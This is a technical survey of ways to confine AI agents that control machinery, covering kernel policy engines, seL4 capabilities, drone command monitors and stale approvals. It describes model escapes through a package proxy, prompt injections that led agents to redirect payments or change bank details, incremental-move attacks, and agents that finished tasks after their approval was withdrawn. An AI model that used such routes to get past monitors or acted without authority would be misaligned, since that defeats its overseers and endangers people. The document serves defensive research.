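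A gateway that runs on another computer is out of the agent's reach, but it has to accept the agent's messages, and a bug in how it handles them can let the agent through. For example, *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) reports that OpenAI models escaped from a test environment in July 2026 through a flaw in its package proxy, a server that was used to download software and was the environment's only connection to the outside.

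Du and colleagues want limits on travel, speed and acceleration to be in the firmware, the software stored in the device itself, or in the control system whenever possible, because those limits then apply to every sender. But an arm's firmware may receive only a target and a speed. It cannot apply the permission table if it doesn't know which agent sent the command or for what task.

Agents must also be unable to change the firmware's limits. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (Amorim, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) describes a weakness of this kind in PX4, a widely used drone autopilot. PX4 limits how fast a drone may pitch forwards or backwards, but the ground station can raise that limit to up to 1,800 degrees per second. Earlier research had found that 221 degrees per second was enough to crash the drone when certain other settings were high.

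The arm cell therefore needs a fixed maximum speed in the firmware and a policy engine with information about the agents and their tasks. It also needs a layer beneath the agents, such as a kernel or hypervisor, that prevents them from bypassing the engine.

### Rules in the Linux kernel

A program has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or use the network, so a check there also covers scripts. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a policy engine that enforces rules inside the Linux kernel. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that lets small programs run in the kernel.

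ActPlane can enforce rules that depend on earlier events. For example, one rule allows an agent to commit code to a project only if the tests have passed since the last edit. ActPlane also attaches labels to programs, files and network connections, and passes the labels on as data moves. If a script reads a file of passwords, the script gets the file's label, and a rule can then stop it from connecting to the internet.

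A rule can notify the agent, block the operation before it happens, or kill the responsible program afterward. Killing the program may be good enough when it has written to the wrong folder, but rules that protect machinery need to block, because a command to a robot arm would already be on its way by the time the program was killed.

ActPlane also lets agents write rules, because a kernel can't enforce a vague instruction such as "run the tests" until somebody works out which command runs this project's tests, and the agent doing the work usually knows. To make this safe, ActPlane gives each program and everything it starts a domain. A child domain inherits all its parent's rules and can add more, but it cannot remove or weaken the inherited ones. A checker in the kernel examines every proposed addition and rejects any that would weaken an inherited rule, even indirectly, such as a new label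 that would trigger an exception in that rule.

Any rule loaded before the agent starts counts as coming from a higher authority. In the arm cell, the operator could load a rule that lets only the policy engine connect to the arm controller. The motion agent could then start a script to analyse camera images, and add a second rule that blocks the script from using the network. An attacker who controlled the motion agent could leave out the second rule but could not remove the first.

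To test ActPlane, Zheng and colleagues took 38 rules from the instruction files of real software projects and generated five recorded sessions for each. In 76 of the 190 sessions the agent complied with the rule, and in 114 it broke the rule directly, through a script, or through a file that looked harmless. An agent then continued each session for up to five steps. A violation counted as resolved if the system caught it and the agent then complied.

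| System | Violations resolved, of 114 | Compliant sessions left alone, of 76 | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model checking each tool call | 44 | 48 | 48.4% |
| Text patterns matched against tool calls | 38 | 48 | 45.3% |
| FIDES, which tracks data between tool calls | 41 | 52 | 48.9% |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 75 | 53.7% |
| ActPlane | 86 | 58 | 75.8% |

The three systems that check tool calls did about as well as ActPlane on direct violations but caught almost none of those hidden in harmless-looking files, because the forbidden operation happened inside a program that the tool call had started. This is the best evidence here for putting the check below the agent's tools.

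Both versions of ActPlane in the table caught about three-quarters of the violations, but agents corrected themselves after 98% of the interventions that came with an explanation and only 31% of those that came without one. For machinery, catching the violation protects people, while the explanation mainly helps the agent finish its work. By that standard the result is less impressive, because about 23% of violations went uncaught. The main cause was that a model had translated the projects' instructions into rules that were sometimes too narrow. After the model revised the rules once, ActPlane caught 94.7%. Nearly all of its 18 wrongful interventions came from rules that were too broad.

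In a separate test on 361 office and personal-assistant tasks, agents without ActPlane behaved unsafely in 106. ActPlane stopped 78 of those, or 74%, using rules that a model wrote from the task descriptions alone. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that were already safe. Some of the unsafe actions it missed were harmful chat messages or file contents, which it does not inspect. Others happened inside another service, such as a change to a database.

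The arm cell would have the same problem, because the kernel on the agent's computer can detect a connection to the arm controller but cannot read the speed in the message. ActPlane could force the motion agent to go through the policy engine, but it could not replace the engine.

ActPlane adds little delay. With 32 rules, it slowed recorded agent sessions by 1.9% and a demanding compilation job by 6.5%, and with 100 rules the slowdown stayed within 8.4%. With 100 rules loaded, opening a file took 13.4 microseconds instead of 0.58, which is still tens of thousands of times faster than the quickest language model judge in the earlier comparison.

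The greater weakness is that all of Linux becomes part of the trusted computing base. An attacker who takes over the kernel can switch ActPlane off, a case that Zheng and colleagues exclude from their threat model. Alhindi argues that the kernel and the containers and proxies around it have too much code to verify and a long record of escapes.

### Capabilities in the seL4 microkernel

Anderson's third requirement for a reference monitor was that it be small enough to analyse completely. The seL4 microkernel comes closest to meeting it. A microkernel does only the few jobs that cannot safely be done elsewhere, and leaves drivers, file systems and networking to ordinary programs. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, gives the kernel's size as about 10,000 lines of C. seL4 can also act as a hypervisor, running a complete Linux system in a virtual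 machine, so an attacker who takes over Linux still does not control seL4 beneath it.

Every permission in seL4 is a capability, which combines a reference to an object with rights over it. For example, a program with a send capability for an endpoint can send messages to whatever program receives from that endpoint. The kernel keeps all capabilities in its own memory, where no program can edit them, and a program can refer to them only by their position in its own list. Each program's list corresponds to a row of Lampson's permission table.

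In the arm cell, the motion agent would hold a capability to send requests to the policy engine. Only the engine would hold one for the driver that communicates with the arm controller. If the motion agent wrote a script to contact the controller directly, the script would have no more capabilities than the agent, so it could not name the driver or send it a message.

Mathematicians usually write proofs for other people to read, but the proofs about seL4 are in a form that a computer can check line by line. The basic one shows that the C code always behaves as its specification predicts. Others show what this behaviour means for security, starting from a policy that lists which components have which kinds of authority over which others:

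- Authority confinement means that no component can ever gain more authority than the policy predicts, whatever the components do and however long the system runs.
- Integrity means that no component can change any data that the policy does not allow it to change, whatever code it runs.

If the motion agent's only authority over another component is to send requests to the engine, it can change nothing outside itself except the engine's message buffer and whether the engine is waiting or running. It cannot alter the engine's rules. This holds for any program in the agent's place, including one written by an attacker much cleverer than the designers, because the proof does not depend on what the program does.

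A further proof of confidentiality shows that components cannot read each other's data without permission. It does not cover timing channels, in which one component infers something from how long another takes. All the proofs assume correct hardware and apply only to certain kernel versions on certain processors. They also do not establish that the policy is correct, so if an engineer mistakenly gives the motion agent a capability for the driver, seL4 will let the agent use the driver.

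### AI agents on seL4

In November 2026, Alhindi described a system in which every AI agent and every tool runs as a separate seL4 component. An agent can call a tool only if it holds a capability for that tool. Each capability carries a number, called a badge, that the kernel delivers with every call and the caller cannot change. The tool can therefore identify the calling agent, as in Lampson's scheme for labelling messages. A tool also runs on its caller's allowance of processor time, so an agent that floods a tool with calls uses up only its own share.

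The test used the banking and workplace chat tasks from AgentDojo, the benchmark on which LogAct was tested. Planted instructions succeeded in 48% of cases when an agent held capabilities for every function, and in 7% when it held only those its task needed. The share of tasks completed under attack fell only slightly, from 46% to 43%. With no attack, it fell from 68% to 58%. That drop is not statistically significant, but there were only 37 such tasks, so it may still be real.

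Alhindi then replaced the model with a script that tried every step of the attack, to represent an attacker who controls the agent's code. The script succeeded in 248 of 249 cases when it had every capability. With the restricted set of capabilities, the kernel stopped 181 of those 248, or 73%.

All the successful attacks used only functions that the task itself required. In many of them, an agent that was supposed to pay a bill sent money to the attacker instead. A capability to send money does not restrict who receives it, so a policy engine between the agent and the tool has to check the values the agent sends, as with topic permissions on a message bus. On seL4, the kernel can guarantee that the agent has no other way to reach the tool.

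The kernel does not inspect messages between agents either. In another test, five agents processed a company's invoices, and only one could read email. A note planted in an email reached the coordinating agent in 23 of 40 runs, and in 7 runs the coordinator changed a supplier's bank details. Alhindi replaced the email agent with a simple program that extracts four fields from each invoice, and the note reached no agent in 40 more runs. The arm cell could handle service notes similarly, with a form that gives the maintenance agent only a requested speed.

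These results are probably close to the best case. The permitted functions came from the benchmark's own solutions, and people who must grant permissions before knowing the task would grant more. The agents used GPT-4o mini, an old and small model. The kernel ran on an emulated processor in a configuration that the seL4 proofs do not cover.

### The HACMS helicopter

The most demanding test of seL4 on a machine came from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme of the US military research agency DARPA. It used the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly itself or carry a pilot. In 2013, DARPA's Red Team, a group of professional attackers, examined the helicopter's original software. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the team broke in within an hour and could have crashed the helicopter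 or flown it anywhere.

The helicopter has two main computers. The flight computer reads the sensors and controls the motion of the aircraft. The mission computer communicates with the ground station, runs the camera and sends instructions to the flight computer. Its original software was a single program of 87,000 lines running on Linux, so a flaw in the camera software could give an attacker everything else. Klein and colleagues describe how the engineers changed it, in a slightly simplified form:

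1. They moved the whole program, with its Linux system, into a virtual machine on seL4. This made it no more secure, but it prepared for the next step.
2. They split the program between two virtual machines, one for the camera and WiFi and one for communication with the ground and management of the mission. A separate component gave both of them access to the network.
3. They rewrote communication, encryption and mission management as small components running directly on seL4, in a language that prevents memory errors. The camera and WiFi stayed on Linux, which the engineers expected to have vulnerabilities.
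4. They analysed the security of the whole, using what they knew about each component and the connections between them.

The programme also built a quadcopter with a simpler design, in which every command to the flight computer passed through a single trusted component. This component held the encryption keys and checked that each command came from the ground station. It was also the only component connected to the driver for the CAN bus, which led to the flight computer. CAN does not authenticate frames, but the camera software could not put any on the bus. The helicopter relied on several trusted components, including the mission manager.

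In February 2017, the helicopter flew a mission near Mesa, Arizona, while under attack. A safety pilot was on board but never touched the controls. The Red Team had all the code and documentation, and the engineers had given them full control of the camera's virtual machine. One attack used the compromised camera software to try to change the helicopter's route and take it into simulated forbidden airspace. Another used a virus on a USB device, which was meant to spread through the mission computer and disable the camera. Both attacks failed, and the helicopter flew safely.

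The Red Team's work on the ground is stronger evidence than the planned attacks, since there were only two. After each phase of the programme, the team looked for weaknesses in the rebuilt parts of both aircraft and found none it could exploit.

The attackers could still send false data from the camera's virtual machine to the mission manager, which was allowed to receive it. Klein and colleagues say the mission manager must therefore validate what the camera sends. Isolation would not stop the arm cell's vision agent from sending false reports either.

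The engineers also say that the method works for security properties that follow from how components are connected, and that it helps much less if those connections change while the system runs or if security depends on many large trusted components. The proofs covered the kernel and some of the code connecting the components, but the argument that the whole aircraft was secure remained informal. An attacker could still jam the radio. The helicopter's flight computer ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system without such proofs. The engineers accepted this because only the mission computer could reach the flight computer.

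The most important limitation for AI agents is that Cofer and colleagues assumed an authorised user may give any command, including one that destroys the aircraft. They reasoned that the designers of a military aircraft should not decide in advance what its operators may need to do. An AI agent with permission to fly the helicopter would count as an authorised user, so if an attacker misled it, the system would still carry out its commands.

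### A command monitor that cannot be bypassed

Amorim and colleagues try to close that gap for small drones. They consider an attacker who has taken over the ground station and can send authenticated but harmful commands, such as opening the parachute while the drone is climbing. A monitor called DATUM can reject such commands by checking the drone's state and the values in the message. But on an ordinary Linux system, an attacker who also controls the operating system can bypass DATUM by sending messages straight to the flight software.

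The design puts the networking software in one virtual machine on seL4, and DATUM and the flight software in another. Commands can cross between them only through shared memory, and DATUM checks them on the other side. An attacker who completely takes over the networking software still has no route around DATUM. The arm cell needs nearly the same design, with an agent in place of the ground station and a policy engine in place of DATUM.

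DATUM recognised all three kinds of harmful command that the researchers tried. They measured the delay in a simulator with two autopilots.

| Arrangement | Delay with ArduPilot | Delay with PX4 |
|---|---|---|
| Linux only | 3.4 ms | 1.0 ms |
| With seL4 isolation | 3.8 ms | 6.7 ms |
| With isolation and DATUM | 4.1 ms | 6.9 ms |

Checking the commands added only about a quarter of a millisecond. Most of PX4's extra delay came from moving messages between the virtual machines, which the researchers think they could do more efficiently. The drones remained controllable, though none of this was tested in real flight. A monitor can also block a sensible command. For example, a skilled pilot might try to open the parachute early to avoid a head-on crash, and DATUM would block the command unless an engineer had written an exception.

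### Drone autonomy software inside seL4

HACMS required a lot of rewriting, and few companies would do that for software that already works. *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (Cofer, 2025) describes a first step by the aerospace company Collins that took less work. Collins's RapidEdge software lets several drones plan and carry out a mission together, with an operator setting only the overall goal. Collins ran the software unmodified in a virtual machine on seL4. In a simulation that included a real onboard computer, the drones completed a surveillance mission and behaved as they had in an earlier flight demonstration.

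RapidEdge needs more than one processor core, but seL4's multicore support was unfinished. So Collins ran one part of the software on seL4 and simulated the rest elsewhere.

Cofer lists isolation and a smaller attack surface among the benefits. Because RapidEdge runs in a single virtual machine, these protect the rest of the computer from RapidEdge but do not protect its parts from each other. An attacker who took over the planning software could still send the autopilot any command that RapidEdge could send. Using a single virtual machine is the first step of the HACMS method, and that step alone did not make the helicopter more secure. The larger gain should come from the firewall and behaviour monitor that Collins plans to add outside the virtual machine, where they could check commands on their way to the autopilot.

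### The falling cost of proofs

Until recently, the main argument against verified software was its cost. The seL4 proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, about 23 for each of the 8,700 lines of C in the kernel at the time, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). A company could justify that cost for a kernel used in many products, but hardly for one factory's policy engine.

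*Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) argues that writing proofs suits language models unusually well, because a small program checks each proof and rejects any that is invalid. A model can therefore make mistakes and try again without a person reviewing every attempt. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs came to 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026).

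The proofs show that test programs built from the libraries finish without crashing or misusing memory. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs apply to 239 entry points and to inputs under 64 megabytes, in a mathematical model of one kind of processor and operating system. Even this limited guarantee would be valuable for a policy engine, because the engine has to read messages from agents that may be compromised, and a memory error in the code that reads them could let an agent take over the engine.

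It would not show that the engine makes the right decisions, because that requires someone to write down exactly what a right decision is. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that this specification is now the bottleneck, because a proof covers only the specification and the model of the software that people chose.

Even the arm's speed limit is easy to specify wrongly. An engine that forwards NaN ("not a number") satisfies a specification that forbids only forwarding speeds above 250 mm/s, because comparing NaN with 250 to see if it is greater returns false. A rule that rejects only speeds above 250 mm/s lets NaN through for the same reason.

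## Permissions that go out of date and sequences of permitted commands

A policy engine that no agent can bypass can still allow a harmful movement if it checks each command only once and in isolation. The cell may change between the approval and the movement, and commands that are each harmless can be dangerous together.

### A hand in the tray after the approval

Suppose the arm is still finishing one movement when the motion agent asks for the next.

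| Time | In the cell | The new command |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Light curtain clear | The motion agent asks to move over the tray at 200 mm/s |
| 0.01 s | Light curtain clear | The engine approves, and the command joins the controller's queue |
| 0.5 s | The technician reaches into the tray | Still in the queue |
| 0.8 s | Hand in the tray | The controller reaches the command |
| 4 s | The technician's hand comes out, leaving a spanner behind | Depends on the controller |

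The engine's approval was correct when given but no longer correct half a second later, which security researchers call a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. If the controller relies on the approval, it sends the arm towards the hand at 0.8 seconds, and only the light curtain can prevent an injury. If it holds the command until the curtain is clear, it starts the arm at 4 seconds and drives the gripper into the spanner.

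In *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*, D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues (2026) used a factory's event log to estimate how often a machine's situation changes before a command takes effect. With a one-minute delay, fewer than 1% of decisions were out of date, but 14% were among those made the moment a machine became idle. With a one-hour delay, between 5% and 43% were out of date. Commands that wait for a person's approval are therefore much more likely to be out of date than commands that wait a second for a model. But the log covers only machines, and a technician can reach into a tray within that second.

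### Commit-time authorisation

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes a remedy for software agents called commit-time authorisation. To commit a change is to make it permanent, for example by writing it to a database. At that moment, the service making the change tests everything that the approval depends on:

- The grant: someone with the authority has approved the action and has not withdrawn the approval.
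- The premises: the facts behind the approval still hold, such as a clear light curtain.
- The dependencies: any earlier steps have finished, such as closing the gripper.
- The binding: the request matches the approved action exactly, including its target and speed.
- The path: nobody has cancelled the job that the action belongs to.

All five items must belong to the same approval. Suppose a supervisor approves moving a robot arm at 200 mm/s over a tray of plastic parts. Someone swaps in a tray of glass, and a second supervisor approves the same move over the glass but then withdraws the approval. A check that treats the items separately finds an approval that is still in force (for the plastic) and an up-to-date record of the tray (the glass), so it lets the arm move, even though nobody now approves that speed over glass.

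Santos-Grueiro reviewed 17 security advisories about now-fixed flaws in the agent products OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code. In five of them, an approval remained in force after a change that should have ended it. For example, OpenClaw would run an approved script after someone had rewritten it. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the product did something the approval had never covered, such as running a command with arguments the user had not seen. Rechecking the facts would not have caught those 12, so tying each approval to a specific action matters at least as much as checking that it is still current. Thirteen of the advisories concern OpenClaw, so the counts are weak evidence of how common either flaw is in other products.

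Santos-Grueiro tested whether agents notice such changes themselves by giving five models 18 tasks, each ending in a permanent change to a local service. The instructions allowed this final step only while the approval and its conditions held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed a fact it depended on. The table shows the number of runs in which the agent completed the task without authority.

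| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

Claude Fable 5 has smaller totals because its provider refused some of the requests. The agents could not have detected some of the changes without a signal, so the "no signal" column does not measure disobedience. The status tool made a large difference only for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the other models used it after the change in at most half of their runs. A notice worked much better, but it cannot help if the change comes after the agent has sent its command.

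No unauthorised change went through when the service itself checked authority at commit, but this follows from the design, because the check and the scoring used the same rule. A more informative result is that capable agents could carry on after a refusal. In a coding test, GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Claude models tried to publish code after the owner had silently withdrawn approval for the live version. The service refused in all 12 runs, and in 11 of them the agent then published to a separately approved test version, as its instructions allowed.

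Selecting and checking a complete approval took less than a millisecond longer than a simpler direct check. But the full exchange between the approval service and the service making the change took about 47 to 57 ms, during which a robot arm moving at 250 mm/s travels up to 14 mm. This delay is acceptable before a movement starts but too long to repeat throughout it.

### Movements have no single moment of commitment

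A database can check an approval and write the change in one indivisible step, but a 600 mm arm movement at 200 mm/s takes three seconds, and a check at the start does not cover what happens after it. The arm also cannot undo a movement. Moving back is a new movement that needs its own check, because it may drag the technician's hand along.

The exact binding and the fresh check of the facts also apply to machinery, but the controller has to keep checking while the arm moves. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes a system that splits each accepted command into guards, invariants and abort conditions. For the arm, a guard could require a part in the gripper before the movement starts, an invariant could require the light curtain to stay clear throughout, and an abort condition could stop the movement if the motor current suddenly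 rises.

D'Agati and colleagues found in an experiment with a simulated production line that the check before the start should run in the controller. Industrial controllers repeatedly read their inputs, run their program and set their outputs. Each cycle is called a scan, and in the experiment it ran every 10 ms. A program sent a command to restart a conveyor, and an operator paused the line a few milliseconds later. In some trials the operator also resumed the line before the command took effect.

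| Last check before the conveyor starts | Started on a paused line, of 1,100 | Started after a pause had ended, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the controller, on a copy of the line's state | 567 | 277 |
| In the controller: is the line running? | 0 | 285 |
| In the controller: has the line's state changed since the check outside? | 0 | 0 |

The copy always lags slightly behind the real state, so a check against the copy can miss a recent change. The figure of 567 depends on when the researchers paused the line and is not a general failure rate.

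For the check in the bottom row, the controller keeps a counter that goes up whenever the line's state changes. Each command carries the counter's value from the earlier check, and the controller runs the command only if the counter still has that value. In the arm cell, a counter for the light curtain might go from 41 to 42 when the hand enters the tray and to 43 when it leaves. The waiting command carries 41, so the controller refuses it and the gripper does not hit the spanner.

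The counter must advance only when something the command depends on changes. If unrelated updates advance it at random, λ times a second on average, and Δ seconds pass between its two readings, the controller refuses a valid command with probability 1 − e^(−λΔ). With 100 updates a second and a gap of 10 ms, that is 63%. D'Agati and colleagues tested a controller with three fast-changing values. A single counter for everything blocked 37% of valid commands at the slowest update rate and all of them at the fastest. A counter for the line's state alone blocked none of 800. For a continuous reading such as motor temperature, the counter should advance only when the reading crosses its limit.

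Stop commands should skip these checks, because an outdated stop does little harm. But a stop can overtake a movement command that is still waiting for its check, and that command then restarts the machine. Without protection against this, a restart command went out after the stop in 238 of 330 trials. When the software recorded the time of each stop and refused any command decided before it, this happened in none of 330 trials.

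All of these tests used software controllers with no physical machinery attached.

### Permits that expire

An approval can also have a time limit. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, calculate the limit from how far the system is from its boundary and how much it has recently been changing:

lifetime in steps = distance to the boundary / average recent change per step

Suppose the arm may move only while everyone is at least 500 mm away. If the nearest person is 1,500 mm away and that distance has been changing by about 100 mm per camera reading, the approval lasts 10 readings. If the person is 700 mm away, it lasts two.

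Shraga and colleagues tested the rule in five simulators of computing systems, such as a sensor network and a job dispatcher. After eight steps, between 3.4% and 24.7% of initially correct approvals had become wrong. Of the approvals the rule still accepted, between 0% and 1.8% were wrong. They measured performance in only one simulator, where a fixed time limit reduced it and the rule did not.

The rule assumes that the near future will resemble the recent past, which is a poor assumption about people. If someone has been standing still, little has changed recently, so the approval lasts a long time, but that person can cover the remaining metre in under a second. Shraga and colleagues call the rule a heuristic, not a safety guarantee. In the arm cell, the rule could determine when to request a new approval, but the controller would still need to check the light curtain.

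Permits can also cover the robot's own software. A program may keep running after someone has withdrawn its approval or replaced the controller it was approved to use. In the Open Robotics forum post *Should robot software have execution authorization separate from deployment?*, a developer presents RLSOK, an open-source layer designed to check for such changes immediately before each command. It checks that the software release, robot and configuration match the approved ones and that the approval is still valid. Its permits to execute are short-lived.

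RLSOK is an early-stage project by one developer, not a proposal from Open Robotics. The developer published a test that used real ROS 2 control software with mock hardware. In that test, RLSOK would have allowed commands under an approved set-up and blocked them after the developer switched to a different arm controller. The recent versions are for evaluation only and send no commands to robots, so the test shows that RLSOK can detect a changed configuration but not that it can stop a robot.

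### Nine permitted moves

Fresh approvals do not prevent harm that comes from several commands together. Suppose the engine allows the arm to move up to 50 mm per command, and the safe workspace ends 400 mm from the centre of the tray on the technician's side. The arm starts at the centre, and the motion agent repeatedly requests 45 mm moves towards the technician. The ninth move takes the arm to 405 mm, which is outside the workspace, but an engine that checks only the length of each move approves it and any that follow.

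Ranathunga and colleagues call this attack "physical actuation sequence abuse". Their policy model checks the whole sequence and detects repeated movements near a boundary. After such movements, the agent keeps only minimal permissions until a person restores the rest.

The simplest remedy is a running total. Before each move, the engine adds the requested distance to the arm's position and refuses the move if the result is beyond 400 mm. It should read the position from the arm's joint sensors instead of adding up past commands, because the arm may have stopped halfway through a move or somebody may have pushed it. The engine should also keep one total for the arm rather than one for each agent. Otherwise, two agents with 400 mm each could together move the arm 800 mm. Budgets shared through delegation have the same problem.

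Some limits apply to a total over a period of time. For example, the engine might allow at most 20 grips in any minute to keep the gripper's motor from overheating. Position sensors cannot show how many grips there have been, so the engine has to record when each one happened.

Other rules concern the order of events. *Sapien* (2026), a policy engine for AI agents, defines each task by the sequences of tool calls it allows. A call goes through only if the agent's past calls plus the new one form the beginning of an allowed sequence. In the arm cell, one sequence could be to close the gripper on a part, lift it, move it over the conveyor and open the gripper. After lifting a part, the agent could not drop it over the tray. The policy would have to allow stopping, and releasing a trapped person, at any point in the sequence.

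A rule can also require that two events concern the same object. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of requiring approval for an object before any irreversible action on it. Approval to scrap part 12 would therefore not cover part 13. These rules depend on a trustworthy record of past events, because an agent that can write its own approval into the record can satisfy any of them.

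### Checking the path and locking the arm

A position check can miss what lies between two permitted positions. The tray and the conveyor may both be clear while the technician's arm is in the way between them. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes a shield, developed by Thumm and Althoff, that checks the path itself. At each control step, the shield does the following:

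1. It takes the next short piece of the intended movement and adds a braking manoeuvre that brings the robot to a stop.
2. It calculates all the space the robot could occupy until it stops, and all the space each part of a nearby person's body could reach in that time.
3. If the two do not overlap, the robot takes the step. If they do, the robot carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed the check.

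The robot therefore always has a stop that the shield has already checked. Each approval also covers only one short step, which deals with most of the timeline problem. When the technician reaches in, the next check fails and the arm brakes.

The shield requires data on where people are and how fast they can move. The basic version assumes a maximum speed for each body part. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) replaces this assumption with camera-based predictions and a statistical estimate of their error. Tighter predictions should reduce unnecessary stops, but the safety guarantee becomes probabilistic.

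Running totals are reliable only if nothing else moves the arm between the check and the movement. The lock in the arm controller ensures this, but a lock is also a permission that can go out of date. Suppose one agent takes the lock and then stalls until the lock expires. A second agent takes the lock and starts a movement. The first agent then recovers and sends its next command as if it still held the lock.

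D'Agati and colleagues mention a common remedy from distributed computing, the fencing token. Each new holder of the lock gets a higher number and attaches it to every command, and the controller rejects any command with a number lower than the highest it has received. If the stalled agent has 7 and its successor has 8, the controller rejects the stalled agent's late command once it has received a command numbered 8. Stop commands should work without the lock.

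### Checking space, time and text together

Runtime verification checks a running system's events against formal rules. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) splits each rule into three aspects: where things are or can go, what happened in what order and how long ago, and what any text means.

The main example is an agent that plans medical evacuation flights. It requests a protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, and adds a mention of ammunition to the free text of the cargo list. It then sends the aircraft across the line. Each step is acceptable alone, but carrying ammunition under a medical marking is a misuse of the emblem. To refuse the crossing, the monitor needs the aircraft's location, a record of the marking, and a way to interpret the cargo text.

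A separate monitor checks each aspect, and the strictest verdict applies. Before an action takes effect, the system tries it on a copy of the simulated world and discards the copy if the monitors reject it. Kekatos and colleagues tested nine attacks and nine harmless sequences for medical evacuation, and nine of each for military supply. The two scenarios gave identical results because the researchers had designed the supply attacks as counterparts of the medical ones.

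| Checks in use | Attacks that succeeded, of 9 |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| Any one aspect | 7 |
| Space and time | 5 |
| Time and text | 4 |
| Space and text | 3 |
| All three, refusing definite violations | 1 |
| All three, also refusing suspected violations | 0 |
| Each call alone, with no memory | 6 |

None of the combinations of aspects refused a harmless sequence, whereas checking each call in isolation refused a third of them. Memory therefore reduced both wrongful refusals and missed attacks. In 400 randomly varied scenarios for each kind of mission, the full set of checks again made no errors, while the best pair missed 28% of the attacks.

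The test was partly bound to show that all three aspects are needed, because the researchers wrote the attacks against their own rules. The text monitor only checks for words on a fixed list, so an attacker could get past it by rephrasing. All the tests were simulations, and the agents planned missions and handled records but did not control any motors.

In a simulated mission with a planner that did not know the rules, enforcement reduced violations from 77% of runs to none, but it also reduced successful deliveries from 100% to 85%. In the failed runs, the planner had no permitted destination within reach.

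When Kekatos and colleagues attacked their own system, they found that three tools could put a patient's record in a forbidden place without triggering the spatial check. The agent could also approve its own release of a record. They fixed both flaws by routing every such tool through the check and counting only approvals from someone other than the agent.

The three checks together took an average of 5.2 microseconds per event, and 99% of events took no more than 13.3 microseconds. These times come from an Apple M4 Pro, a much faster processor than most machine controllers have.

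### Memory and time on a small controller

On a small controller, the designer needs to know in advance the most memory a check can use and the longest it can take. A check that is usually fast but occasionally overruns the control cycle could delay the command that stops the arm. Chepuri and Srivastava also point out that the slowest checks matter more for a physical robot than the average time. They suggest verifying a mission's digital signature once and storing the result in protected memory, so that each action needs only the quicker tests.

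Enforcing the rule of 20 grips a minute requires storing 20 timestamps, or 160 bytes at eight bytes each, however long the cell runs. A rule that requires approval for every part has no such natural limit. *Type-safe Monitoring of Parameterized Streams* (2026) addresses such rules in RTLola, a language engineers have used to write monitors for unmanned aircraft. An analysis before use can establish a fixed memory limit for simpler rules. The paper's extension lets a monitor open a record for each new object and close it later, and the analysis can still rule out attempts to read a record that does not exist.

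If the memory fills up anyway, a controller that loses the record of an approval will refuse a command unnecessarily. If it loses the record that an approval was withdrawn, or that a grip has already counted towards the limit, it will permit a command it should refuse. The controller should therefore refuse new work when its tables are full, but still accept stop commands.

D'Agati and colleagues measured their software on two small computers, a Raspberry Pi 4 and a VisionFive 2. On one processor core, it checked about 150 to 170 commands a second, at about 6 ms each, and used just under 100 MB of memory. That is fast enough to check an agent's requests, but the software is too demanding for many motor controllers. A small computer can instead keep the history and apply the longer rules, so that the controller only has to compare a counter. In their simulated controller, which ran on a server,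 a whole scan including that comparison averaged at most 5.4 microseconds of the 10 ms available.

In a version of the test on OpenPLC, an open-source industrial controller, the 16-bit counter returned to zero after about 327 seconds and after every restart, so an old command's number could become valid again. At the same rate, a 32-bit counter would run for about eight months before returning to zero. The controller would also need to keep a restart number in permanent memory so that it could reject commands approved before a power cut.

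## Passing permissions between agents

The planning agent in the arm cell isn't allowed to move the arm, but it gives jobs to the motion agent, which is. Suppose someone hides an instruction in a customer's order and the planning agent passes it on as a job. The motion agent then sends the policy engine a request under its own name. The engine finds an entry for that agent and that action, the speed is in range and the light curtain is clear. Every check passes and the arm moves, even though the job came from an agent that isn't allowed to move it.

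### The confused deputy

The motion agent here is a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write files in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The billing file was in the same directory. Users could choose a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

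The compiler ran with both the user's authority and its own, and had no way to specify which to use for each file. The system's engineers added a call for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy concluded that users should hand over a capability instead of a file name. A capability identifies a file and also proves the right to use it. Anyone could type the billing file's name, but a user without a capability for that file would have had nothing to hand over.

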